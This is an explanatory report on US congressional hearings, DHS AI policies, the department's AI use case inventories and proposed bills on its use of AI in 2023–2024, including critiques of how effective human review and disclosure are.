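# Congressional Hearings and Legislation on the Department of Homeland Security's Use of AI, 2023–2024

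## How Congress oversees AI at the Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the cabinet department responsible for border control, immigration, transport security, disaster response and civilian cybersecurity. During the 118th Congress (2023–2024), House and Senate committees held hearings on how DHS uses and governs artificial intelligence (AI), and members introduced bills to direct or limit that use. The department's chief information officer, Eric Hysen (2023), wrote in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, that DHS deals with more people each day than any other federal agency. Some of the department's AI helps officers decide whom to stop, search or let through.

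DHS consists largely of separate agencies, which it calls components. Five of them matter most here:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the borders and the official ports of entry, and uses AI with cameras and drones to spot unauthorized crossings.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces immigration law inside the country and investigates cross-border crime, using AI to search large data sets for signs of smuggling and trafficking.
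- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air travelers and their bags. It matches some travelers' faces to photographs on file and has studied AI for reading X-ray images.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises the owners of pipelines, railways and other critical infrastructure, so its work covers both attacks on AI and attacks that use it.
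- US Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications for immigration benefits such as citizenship, and planned in 2023 to use AI to move simpler cases along faster.

Mark Green, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, described most of these uses in his opening statement at a May 2024 hearing, published as *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025). Hysen described the face matching and the immigration casework.

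### The committees and their powers

Many committees have some say over DHS, but three matter most for overseeing its AI. Congress listed these three as the "appropriate congressional committees" in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which is printed in the notes to the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*.

The House Homeland Security Committee oversees DHS and writes most House bills about it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs oversees both DHS and the operations of the federal government as a whole. In the House, the Oversight Committee handles government-wide operations. Its subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation took up the federal government's use of AI in 2023 under Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican.

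This division of labor helps explain who testified where. Mace's subcommittee wanted to know how agencies across the government were using AI, and it called DHS alongside the Defense Department and the White House science office. Other committees have narrower jurisdiction. The judiciary committees handle immigration law, the Senate Commerce Committee handles TSA, and the appropriations committees set the budgets.

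Hearings are a committee's most visible tool. Witnesses submit written statements, often testify under oath, and may have to answer further questions in writing, sometimes at length. In *Securing the Nation* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of a hearing on aging DHS computer systems, Hysen's written replies take up about as many pages as the hearing itself.

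Chairs also use letters to question the department. In May 2023 Mace wrote to Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, about a new DHS task force on AI. She praised its goal but criticized its lack of attention to border security, and she asked for a staff briefing, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Questions DHS About New AI Task Force* (2023). In the letter, which the committee published as the *Mayorkas AI Task Force Letter* (2023), she also warned that the task force would further complicate an already fragmented federal approach to AI. Such letters have no legal force. A committee that gets no satisfactory reply can issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, but the majority party controls that power, so minority members generally cannot compel a response.

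Reporting requirements that Congress writes into law continue even after a committee chair loses interest. For example, the 2022 act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to brief the three committees quarterly until it had a way to build AI safeguards into federal contracts, and annually after that.

Writing law is Congress's strongest power and the hardest to use. A member introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee, which may amend it and report it back for a vote. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. This must all happen within one Congress. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and bills not enacted by then lapsed. Sponsors who wanted to try again had to reintroduce them in the 119th.

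Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate homeland security committee, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. Peters reported it from committee on December 16, 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), eighteen days before the term ended, and the bill ran out of time. Sponsors often avoid this problem by attaching a bill to a larger measure that Congress is almost certain to pass. Both of the AI statutes that bound DHS most directly in 2023 became law this way.

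### The rules in force when the hearings began

DHS already had many instructions to follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents in a review of what agencies had to do about AI. Two of the laws and one of the orders most influenced the hearings on DHS.

Executive Order 13960, which President Donald Trump issued in December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy AI in government and required agencies to publish lists of their AI applications, known as AI use case inventories. A president can revoke an executive order at will, but Congress put the inventory requirement into statute two years later with the Advancing American AI Act. For five years, the act directs OMB to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it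 public.

The duty to publish applies only "to the extent practicable" and is subject to laws and policies that protect privacy, sensitive law enforcement information and national security. These exceptions could cover a good deal of DHS's AI, much of which serves law enforcement. The act also exempts the intelligence community, which includes DHS's intelligence office. Hysen testified in September 2023 that DHS had published 41 uses of AI, and the completeness of that list was questioned at the same hearing.

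The AI in Government Act became law on December 27, 2020, as part of a year-end spending package. It gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. The memorandum had to cover, among other things, ways to remove barriers to AI and best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a written determination that it neither used AI nor expected to.

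OMB was required to publish a draft of its AI guidance for public comment by June 2021 and issue the final memorandum by September 23, 2021, but it did not issue the memorandum until March 2024. At the House Oversight Committee's hearing on September 14, 2023, published as *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Mace put the delay at more than two years. That was correct for the draft, but the memorandum was then nine days short of two years late. In the meantime, DHS had to write its own AI policy without the government-wide guidance that Congress had meant agencies to start from.

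DHS had to write one because of the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on December 23, 2022 as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. Most of the act concerns agencies in general, but section 7224(b) is about DHS alone. It gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days, until June 21, 2023, to issue "policies and procedures" on two subjects:

- the acquisition and use of AI;
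- the risks and impacts of AI-enabled systems, including the data behind machine learning, so as to ensure "full consideration" of their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and of security against misuse, degradation or being made inoperable.

The act required the secretary to do this with four DHS officials: the head of procurement, the head of information technology, the chief privacy officer, and the officer responsible for civil rights and civil liberties. The secretary could also include anyone else who seemed relevant. The privacy officer and the civil rights officer also had to report to Congress on any extra staff or money the work might need. A separate provision gave the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, the same 180 days to identify the training and investment the inspector general's staff needed to understand AI systems and how to audit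 them.

The duties in section 7224(b) are procedural. The section does not ban any use of AI, set a standard of accuracy, or require the secretary to send the finished policy to Congress. "Full consideration" is hard to enforce because an agency can fully consider a harm and still accept it. The strongest requirement is the guaranteed role for the privacy and civil rights officers. That role has no expiry date, whereas the act's provisions on contract safeguards and pilot projects end after five years.

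### How DHS responded

Mayorkas created the DHS AI Task Force by memorandum on April 20, 2023, to "advance specific mission applications of AI", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*. Hysen co-chaired it with Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Chief Sets AI Task Force to Evaluate Repercussions*, its early subjects included detecting fentanyl shipments, digital forensics in child exploitation cases, supply chain integrity and AI's effect on critical infrastructure.

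In August 2023, Mayorkas signed the document Congress had ordered, Policy Statement 139-06 on how components may acquire and use AI. It was between six and ten weeks late. Hysen called it the department's "foundational policy on responsible AI use" and confirmed that the defense act had required it. DHS published it in September, together with a directive on facial recognition. At the same time, Mayorkas gave Hysen a second post as the department's first chief AI officer, responsible for promoting AI while maintaining safety protocols, as Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) reported.

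The policy statement, as quoted in the homeland security trade publication HSToday, allows DHS to acquire and use AI only in keeping with the Constitution and other law, and only where AI makes the department's work more effective. DHS may not use AI to make or support decisions based on "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality, disability and other characteristics. It also may not use AI for "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals."

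The statement also committed DHS to developing a risk management framework and evaluating every AI use case early in its life, with additional advice and oversight for higher-risk ones. Six senior officials, including the four Congress had named in the act, were to form an AI Policy Working Group that would advise components on reducing risks and recommend a lasting governance system to the secretary. A directive and instruction, the department's more permanent kinds of rule, were due within twelve months.

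DHS met the statute's requirement largely with principles and a promise of more detailed rules. Its prohibitions are also qualified. The ban on "improper" mass surveillance, for example, leaves open what mass surveillance would be proper, and the officials who apply the policy work for the department it restrains. Still, the statement put all AI uses under one policy and gave the privacy and civil rights officers a continuing role in the process, which is roughly what Congress had asked for.

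DHS issued the permanent directive in January 2025, about five months late and shortly before the Biden administration left office. It included rules on how components buy, test and operate AI and report incidents, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. It also set clearer limits on AI use. ExecutiveGov, another trade site, reported that DHS could no longer use AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action or for denying someone a government benefit. In 2023, DHS had set a similar limit on enforcement based on facial recognition.

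### The hearings of 2023 and 2024

DHS officials testified at two of the eight main hearings. The House Oversight subcommittee's September 2023 hearing with Hysen was about AI, while a Senate homeland security subcommittee's hearing in May 2023 was about outdated computer systems. AI came up at the Senate hearing because Mitt Romney of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, suggested discussing it as both a new threat to those systems and a possible help in updating them. Hysen told the senators that AI offered a chance to modernize but carried risks of bias and of use by adversaries, and that the task force was still early in its work.

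Peters held a series of three AI hearings at the full Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, none with a DHS witness. The first, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered the technology's promise and risks. The second, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), followed in May. The third, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), covered how agencies buy AI and began three hours before Hysen's House hearing on the same day.

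The House Homeland Security Committee also relied on outside witnesses, who could advise members on what to ask DHS but could not answer for what the department was doing. In *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who led the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said he hoped the panel would help members develop questions for DHS and CISA, which faced deadlines the following year under President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Green called the May 2024 hearing to take testimony from "private-sector stakeholders". That July, two subcommittees held *Smart Investments* (2025), a hearing on border technology, including AI.

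| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses | Anyone from DHS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Senate homeland security committee | Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University), Jason Matheny (RAND) | No |
| May 16, 2023 | Senate homeland security committee | Artificial Intelligence in Government | Richard Eppink (ACLU of Idaho), Taka Ariga (GAO), Lynne Parker (University of Tennessee), Daniel Ho (Stanford), Jacob Siegel (writer) | No |
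| May 31, 2023 | Senate homeland security committee, emerging threats subcommittee | Securing the Nation: Modernizing DHS's Mission-Critical Legacy IT Systems | Eric Hysen (DHS), Charles Armstrong (Federal Emergency Management Agency), Yemi Oshinnaiye (TSA), Kevin Walsh (GAO) | Yes, three; AI a side topic |
| September 14, 2023 | Senate homeland security committee | Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement | Rayid Ghani (Carnegie Mellon), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Devaki Raj (formerly CrowdAI), William Roberts (ASI Government), Michael Shellenberger (Public) | No |
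| September 14, 2023 | House Oversight subcommittee | How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence? | Arati Prabhakar (White House science office), Craig Martell (Defense Department), Eric Hysen (DHS) | Yes |
| December 12, 2023 | House Homeland Security Committee, cybersecurity subcommittee | Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence | Ian Swanson (Protect AI), Debbie Taylor Moore (IBM), Timothy O'Neill (Hitachi Vantara), Alex Stamos (SentinelOne) | No |
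| May 22, 2024 | House Homeland Security Committee | Advancing Innovation (AI): Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Defend and Secure the Homeland | Troy Demmer (Gecko Robotics), Michael Sikorski (Palo Alto Networks), Ajay Amlani (iProov), Jake Laperruque (Center for Democracy and Technology) | No |
| July 9, 2024 | House Homeland Security Committee, border and oversight subcommittees | Smart Investments: Technology's Role in a Multi-Layered Border Security Strategy | Thaddeus Cleveland (sheriff, Terrell County, Texas), Carl Landrum (Dedrone), David Berteau (Professional Services Council) | No |

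## Eric Hysen's testimony and the questions he was asked

Hysen testified about DHS's use of AI before Nancy Mace's House Oversight subcommittee on September 14, 2023. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, testified alongside him. Hysen opened by telling members that Mayorkas had named him DHS's first chief AI officer that day. The hearing ran from 1:02 to 2:41 p.m., with a break for votes, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript.

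Hysen spoke about AI only in general terms at the May Senate hearing on outdated DHS computer systems, but he gave examples when he testified in September.

### The cases and their numbers

Hysen's main example came from San Ysidro, the border crossing in San Diego. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles enter there every day, and an officer has less than a minute to assess each one. Unlike airline passengers, drivers generally send no information ahead. In the written testimony that the House Oversight Committee published, Hysen described a car that one of CBP's machine learning models (software that learns patterns from past data) flagged because of its suspicious crossing history. The model issued the alert in less than 1.4 seconds. The officer considered it and sent the car for a fuller search, which turned up over 75 kilograms of drugs in the rear quarter panels and gas tank. At the hearing,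 Hysen said the drugs included nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 of methamphetamine.

Hysen added that referrals from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year, totaling thousands of kilograms of drugs. To judge how good the models are, one would also need to know how many alerts they issued, how many cars officers searched as a result, and how many of those searches found nothing.

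Suppose, for illustration, that all 240 seizures took place at San Ysidro, where about ten million cars would have crossed between New Year and the hearing. If the models flagged one car in 1,000, roughly 2% of their 10,000 or so alerts led to drugs. If they flagged one car in 10,000, nearly a quarter of about 1,000 alerts did. Hysen's figure is consistent with both rates, although the second would be impressive and the first would mean that officers either searched thousands of innocent drivers' cars or dismissed most of the alerts.

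Even a good hit rate wouldn't show how much the models helped. Officers found drugs before they had the models, by watching drivers and following hunches, and they might have caught some of the 240 loads anyway. A fair test would be to search the same number of cars chosen the old way and compare the number of seizures. The count of 240 also leaves out the loads that the models missed. Hysen said that in the past the officer would have had no cause to look harder at the San Ysidro car. That is a reasonable claim about one car, but it doesn't show whether officers would have made the other 239 seizures without the models.

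The Border Patrol had set up more than 200 mobile surveillance towers along the southwest border, away from the crossings. Their software picks out possible threats in camera images and presents them to agents, who decide what to do. Hysen said the towers freed agents to spend more time in the field. He did not say how many detections the towers had made or how many were correct.

Operation Renewed Hope, an investigation of online child sexual abuse, had identified 311 previously unknown victims. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of ICE, had announced the operation's completion a month earlier. Agents used AI to enhance older images, which gave them new leads in cold cases, and the operation led to arrests and several rescues. But 311 is the total for the whole operation, which also relied on agents' expertise and on partners in the United States and abroad. Hysen did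 not say how many victims the enhanced images had helped to identify.

The example closest to most Americans' experience was face matching at airports. Hysen had used TSA's Touchless PreCheck in Detroit, where he checked a bag, passed security and boarded a Delta flight with his ID in his pocket. At the checkpoint, the system photographs travelers who have opted in, turns each photograph into a template (a numerical summary of the face), and looks for a match in a gallery of templates made from passport, visa or similar photographs. This is one-to-many matching. TSA also accepted digital driver's licenses from seven states. For these, it compares the traveler's face only with the photograph on the license, which is one-to-one matching. Hysen said that TSA had thoroughly tested the PreCheck algorithm for effectiveness and demographic bias, and that these systems verified identity better than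 the human eye. He gave no error rates for either kind of match.

### The safeguards he promised

Hysen committed the department to testing its AI rigorously for effectiveness, bias, disparate impact and harm to privacy. He said DHS was working with its chief privacy officer and its civil rights officer "from day one", and was implementing the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Air travelers could decline face matching at any time and have an officer check their ID instead.

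DHS had already signed Policy Statement 139-06, and Hysen promised in his written testimony that a facial recognition policy would follow "in the near future." DHS issued that policy before he spoke. He also promised employee guidance on commercial generative AI and a cautious trial of such tools for tasks like writing first drafts of routine documents. DHS launched an internal chatbot in December 2024, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

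Most of these commitments had no date or measure, so Congress had little to hold the department to. Hysen also weakened one of them within his written testimony. Near the beginning, he said DHS would ensure that its AI was "clearly explainable to the people we serve," but three pages later he said it would be transparent and explainable "to the extent possible." Under the second version, a driver pulled over at San Ysidro because of a pattern in the car's crossing history may have little assurance of an explanation.

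### What members asked

Members asked Hysen very few questions. Only two questioned him directly: Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, and Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican who had joined the subcommittee for the day. Mace spent her five minutes asking Prabhakar how often she had briefed President Biden on AI, how well he understood it, and why OMB's guidance was late. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, questioned Prabhakar and Martell.

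Langworthy asked whether better AI would give criminals more opportunity to exploit children, and what DHS was doing about adversaries who use AI in cyberattacks. Hysen agreed that both were concerns. He pointed back to Operation Renewed Hope in answering the question about children, and said that the task force and CISA were looking at how to help critical infrastructure owners protect themselves from cyberattacks. When Langworthy asked all three witnesses about regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision, Hysen deferred to the White House.

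Higgins, a former law enforcement officer, asked about the department's own AI and said he strongly opposed the government using AI to enforce laws and regulations. He told Hysen that engineers had forgotten how to use slide rules and that most people could no longer read a map. He asked whether an alert about a car's crossing pattern would dull an officer's instincts in the same way.

Hysen acknowledged the risk but said DHS was using AI as "decision support" and that "our officers are the ones responsible for making law enforcement decisions." He added that AI could take over repetitive paperwork, which he thought did more to dull officers' focus. Higgins replied, "That is the answer I was hoping for," and the hearing ended.

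Higgins had asked what happens to officers' judgment when they work with AI, and Hysen told him who is responsible for the decision, which did not quite answer the question. An officer can be fully responsible for a decision and still be in the habit of doing what the software suggests. Martell had given a better argument for human review a few minutes earlier. He said that every model will sometimes be wrong, so if a system labels a school bus as a truck, a person should be able to correct it. That works when the person can see the bus, but an officer looking at an alert about crossing history can't check it as easily without searching the car.

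The subcommittee also missed a chance to ask about DHS's AI use case inventory, which then had 41 entries. In her opening statement, Mace cited a Stanford University white paper that found some agencies had left important uses off their inventories. Her example was DHS, which had omitted "an important facial recognition program." (The official transcript has DHS "submitting" the program, an evident slip.) Mace and Langworthy then raised the gaps in agencies' inventories with Prabhakar, who called the effort a work in progress. Nobody asked Hysen about DHS's omission, though he was the one witness who could have explained it. The transcript's index lists written follow-up questions for Martell and Prabhakar, but none for him.

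### What became of the inventory

DHS added to its AI inventory within two months. The new entries included facial comparison and machine learning uses, according to *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, called the late and incomplete disclosure "concerning" and said that such inventories are only as valuable as agencies' compliance with them.

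In December 2023, GAO reported incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported using AI. It recommended that DHS add all the required information to its inventory. DHS agreed and submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence, but GAO found that the inventory still had gaps.

In a separate report in February 2024, GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses on DHS's list, and officials told GAO that one of them wasn't AI. The department had no step for checking whether an entry was AI. In October 2024, it added one that made a named manager in each component responsible for accuracy, and GAO closed the recommendation.

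The strongest support for Mace's complaint came in February 2025 from an audit by the DHS inspector general. The audit credited the department with progress, such as appointing a chief AI officer, but identified 20 areas for improvement, as Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported. It also found that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. These uses were already on the department's internal list, but it had kept them off the public one without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). So DHS had left out more than the one program Mace mentioned, and it had known about many of the others.

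By then the public list was much longer. DHS's 2023 inventory eventually listed 67 uses, and its December 2024 inventory listed 158 active uses, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. In a post introducing the longer list, DHS (2024) called it a step toward transparency and said the department had published its AI uses every year since 2022. The next inventory, in January 2026, had more than 200 active uses. ICE had added 25 since the previous summer, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

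GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. GAO had asked DHS for this information in 2023. It did not establish whether any of the systems gave accurate results or how they affected people. A complete entry can also record unfinished work. ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people in the field, listed the impact assessment as incomplete, although officers were already using the app.

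GAO's finding also came before DHS revised the list. OMB had told agencies to have safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI by April 3, 2026, or stop using it. DHS posted its update in July. Most of the missing details about safeguards were now there, but some older ones had gone, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described:

- CBP moved an identity app for travelers out of the high-impact category, gave no reason, and erased the safeguards it had previously listed.
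- ICE reclassified its license plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress."
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January list had shown it as not yet deployed.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. It had used the tool since February 2019, so the score was in use throughout the hearings of 2023 and 2024.

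Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gave DHS credit for updating the list during the year and called the translation entry a model of good disclosure. But Bowman objected that when DHS lowers a system's risk rating, it publishes less about that system, just when it most needs to explain itself. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

Other critics doubt that the public can learn enough even from a full entry. For instance, DHS states in the inventory that it has "sufficient" monitoring for Mobile Fortify, but publishes no results or performance rate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, contended that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding on completeness. They also complained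 that the inventory has too little detail for anyone to judge a particular system's risks and effects, which is compatible with GAO's finding and seems right. Hysen's testimony had the same weakness, since he said plenty about what the tools were for and almost nothing about how often they were wrong.

### Whether an officer's review is enough

Hysen's reply to Higgins has since become important to how DHS classifies its AI. Under OMB's policy of April 2025, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm, train its users and give those affected a way to appeal. OMB presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular use is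 not.

In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, many of them at CBP and ICE. FedScoop found that for most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supports a decision. Hysen had used the same point to reassure a worried Higgins in 2023, but it can now exempt a tool from the safeguards.

The surveillance towers from Hysen's testimony are among the exempted uses. DHS reasons that the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect." *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argued that the towers do more than extend an agent's eyesight. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the software determines what they see, and its alerts determine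 where armed officers go. On this view, the alert is a principal basis for sending them, and the encounter that follows can have serious consequences for a migrant.

Froude also claimed more broadly that nobody can review an AI output independently because it will already have influenced them. The evidence offered for this is thin and rests partly on research into how fake news creates false memories. An agent checking a camera image is in a very different situation, and can ignore an alert if the image shows a cow.

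The argument about selection is harder to answer. Human review can catch false alarms, but agents never review what the software did not flag. Hysen's testimony described such a case. He wrote that CBP could not have people examine every scan of cargo and vehicles without slowing trade dramatically, so AI would review the scans first and staff would concentrate on the riskier shipments. The wording of OMB's test also favors the critics. An output need only be "a" principal basis for a decision, so the AI's output can still qualify when an officer's judgment is another principal basis. DHS's 2025 directive is easier to satisfy because it bars AI output only from being the *sole* basis for a law enforcement action. A final human decision meets that requirement, but does not settle whether the AI output was a principal basis under OMB's test.

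The two sides also disagree about what ELITE, an ICE tool built by the data company Palantir, actually does. DHS says it extracts addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants, and that officers check the resulting leads before acting on them. DHS has ruled the tool not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. But in the same entry, as copied on the independent website DHS AI Explorer, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers use to coordinate enforcement operations.

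Internal ICE documents obtained by the news site 404 Media suggest that ELITE has a still larger role. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that the documents describe maps of potential deportation targets, dossiers on individuals, and a score for how likely an address is to be current. Officers' sworn testimony and later reporting indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas. If so, the tool helps determine which neighborhoods officers go to, which seems to go beyond providing address data. Little is public about ELITE's accuracy or how officers check its leads.

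Data on how often officers reject a tool's suggestions, and how often they are right to, could settle part of the dispute. Regular, correct rejections would show that their review is a real safeguard. If officers accept nearly all the suggestions, the review may be a formality or the tool may be very good, and error rates would show which. Much the same figures were missing from Hysen's account of the 240 seizures.

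A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that it gives the chief AI officer, a post Hysen was the first to hold, a new power to waive any of its requirements, even its outright prohibitions. The directive keeps the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Under it, the chief privacy officer, one of the two officials Hysen had promised to involve from the start, no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, only that it complies with them.

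A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Bowman objected that it needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress and no end date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. ICE said its AI remains subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements. It has a new $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people, and said it would check any AI used under that contract against the directive.

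## The bills: what they would have required and what became of them

Congress enacted none of the main bills of 2023 and 2024 on DHS's use of AI. Most would have helped the department acquire AI or required it to manage AI more carefully. Only two would have stopped it from using a tool it already had. Sponsors reintroduced several of the bills in the 119th Congress and added new ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last known step |
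|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Innovative Border Technologies Act | Lou Correa (D-California), Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) | Require a DHS plan for AI and other new technology at the border | Passed the House in September 2024 and March 2025 |
| PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) | Gary Peters, Thom Tillis | Make agencies classify, test and monitor their AI | Left committee in December 2024, then lapsed |
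| PATHS Act | Michael Guest (R-Mississippi), Glenn Ivey (D-Maryland) | Extend flexible contracting, with notice to Congress of AI projects | Passed the House in September 2024 and March 2025 |
| AI Leadership Training Act (S. 1564) | Gary Peters, Mike Braun (R-Indiana) | Train federal managers in AI | Lapsed |
| AI Training Expansion Act (H.R. 4503) | Nancy Mace | Extend existing AI training to more federal staff | Lapsed |
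| Traveler Privacy Protection Act | Jeff Merkley (D-Oregon), John Kennedy (R-Louisiana) | Stop TSA's face scanning unless Congress authorizes it | Lapsed; revised bill introduced in 2025 |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | August Pfluger (R-Texas) | Have DHS assess terrorists' use of AI | Passed the House in November 2025 |
| Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act | Bennie Thompson (D-Mississippi) | Confine face-matching phone apps to ports of entry | Introduced in January 2026 |

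### A plan for the border

The Emerging Innovative Border Technologies Act would require DHS, within 180 days, to send Congress a plan for finding and deploying new border technology, including AI. The House passed it unanimously in September 2024, ExecutiveGov reported, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a companion bill that November (U.S. Senate, 2024) and reintroduced it in 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). Her versions specify technologies "that are safe and secure", a phrase that is not in the House's 2025 text.

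The House's *Emerging Innovative Border Technologies Act* would require DHS to send Congress a plan that describes each planned technology program, with its goals and timeline, and identifies older systems that CBP could replace. The plan would also have to include "an assessment of the privacy and security impact on border communities." Congress would not have to approve the plan, and a bad privacy assessment would not stop DHS from deploying any of the technology.

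The bill would also authorize CBP to keep Innovation Teams, small groups that adapt commercial technology for border work. Each team would need performance measures, including the rate at which its projects become "programs of record", meaning established programs with their own place in the budget. That rate measures adoption, so a team could score well by moving inaccurate tools into regular use. More usefully, DHS would have to report the contributions "directly attributable" to the teams, a standard that Hysen's count of 240 drug seizures would not have met.

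### Buying a face-matching system under the PREPARED for AI Act

The PREPARED for AI Act covered the whole federal government and was by far the most detailed of these bills. To see how Peters's original text (U.S. Senate, *PREPARED for AI Act*, 2024) would have worked, suppose a DHS component wants software that identifies people by comparing photographs taken on the street with a government database.

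DHS would first need a chief AI officer, which it already had, and an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary and including privacy and civil rights officials. The component would then classify the system's risk as low, medium, high or unacceptable. A use would be high-risk if the system's output was presumed to be "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, liberties or privacy. If officers relied on a match to decide whether to detain someone, the system would probably qualify.

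Under the bill, DHS could still have argued that a match merely supports an officer's decision, as it now does for many tools under OMB's very similar test, but it would have had to publish its reasoning in the AI inventory. *Senate Report 118-291* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024) summarizes the committee's amended version, which would also have required GAO to report every year on whether agencies were classifying their AI properly. GAO could then have checked the 46 exemptions that DHS claimed in January 2026.

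Next comes the contract. Starting a year after enactment, the component could not buy a high-risk system unless the contract included certain terms:

- The component could use the software only under the conditions its makers designed it for. A system that works on well-lit portraits at an airport counter may do worse on a moving face at night.
- The vendor would have to report any adverse incident, explain its cause and hand over the related data.
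- DHS could suspend the system if the risks to rights or safety became unacceptable.
- The government would keep its rights to the photographs, so that the vendor could not use them without permission to improve its commercial products. The secretary could waive this requirement in writing.

The vendor would also have had to supply test results, including precision (the share of the system's matches that are correct), recall (the share of true matches that it finds), and measures of fairness. The public might not have seen these results, because the bill seems intended to exempt vendors' documents from the Freedom of Information Act, although the exemption's cross-reference points instead to a paragraph about a GAO review.

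Before officers could use the system, the component would have had to test it in a real-world setting and set rules for human involvement. It would also have had to train officers to recognize when to disregard a match and to avoid relying too much on the software. This training requirement came closer to addressing Clay Higgins's worry about officers' instincts than Hysen's reply did. Once the system was running, the chief AI officer would have overseen continued testing, kept a procedure for shutting it down, and reviewed the safeguards at least once a year. AI already in use would have had to meet these requirements within 270 days.

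The original bill let the head of an agency waive the pre-deployment rules for a particular use, but only in the interests of national security and for a year at a time. Each waiver would have to reach Congress within 15 days. The waiver power in DHS's September 2026 directive is much looser.

The bill would also have banned agencies outright from using three kinds of AI: systems that read emotions from faces, systems that infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data so that officials can act on them, and social scoring. Matching a face to a name does not fall under any of these. ICE's "Hurricane Score" might have been a harder case, because it rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, which resembles scoring their trustworthiness. However, the ban covered only social scoring that might lead to discriminatory outcomes.

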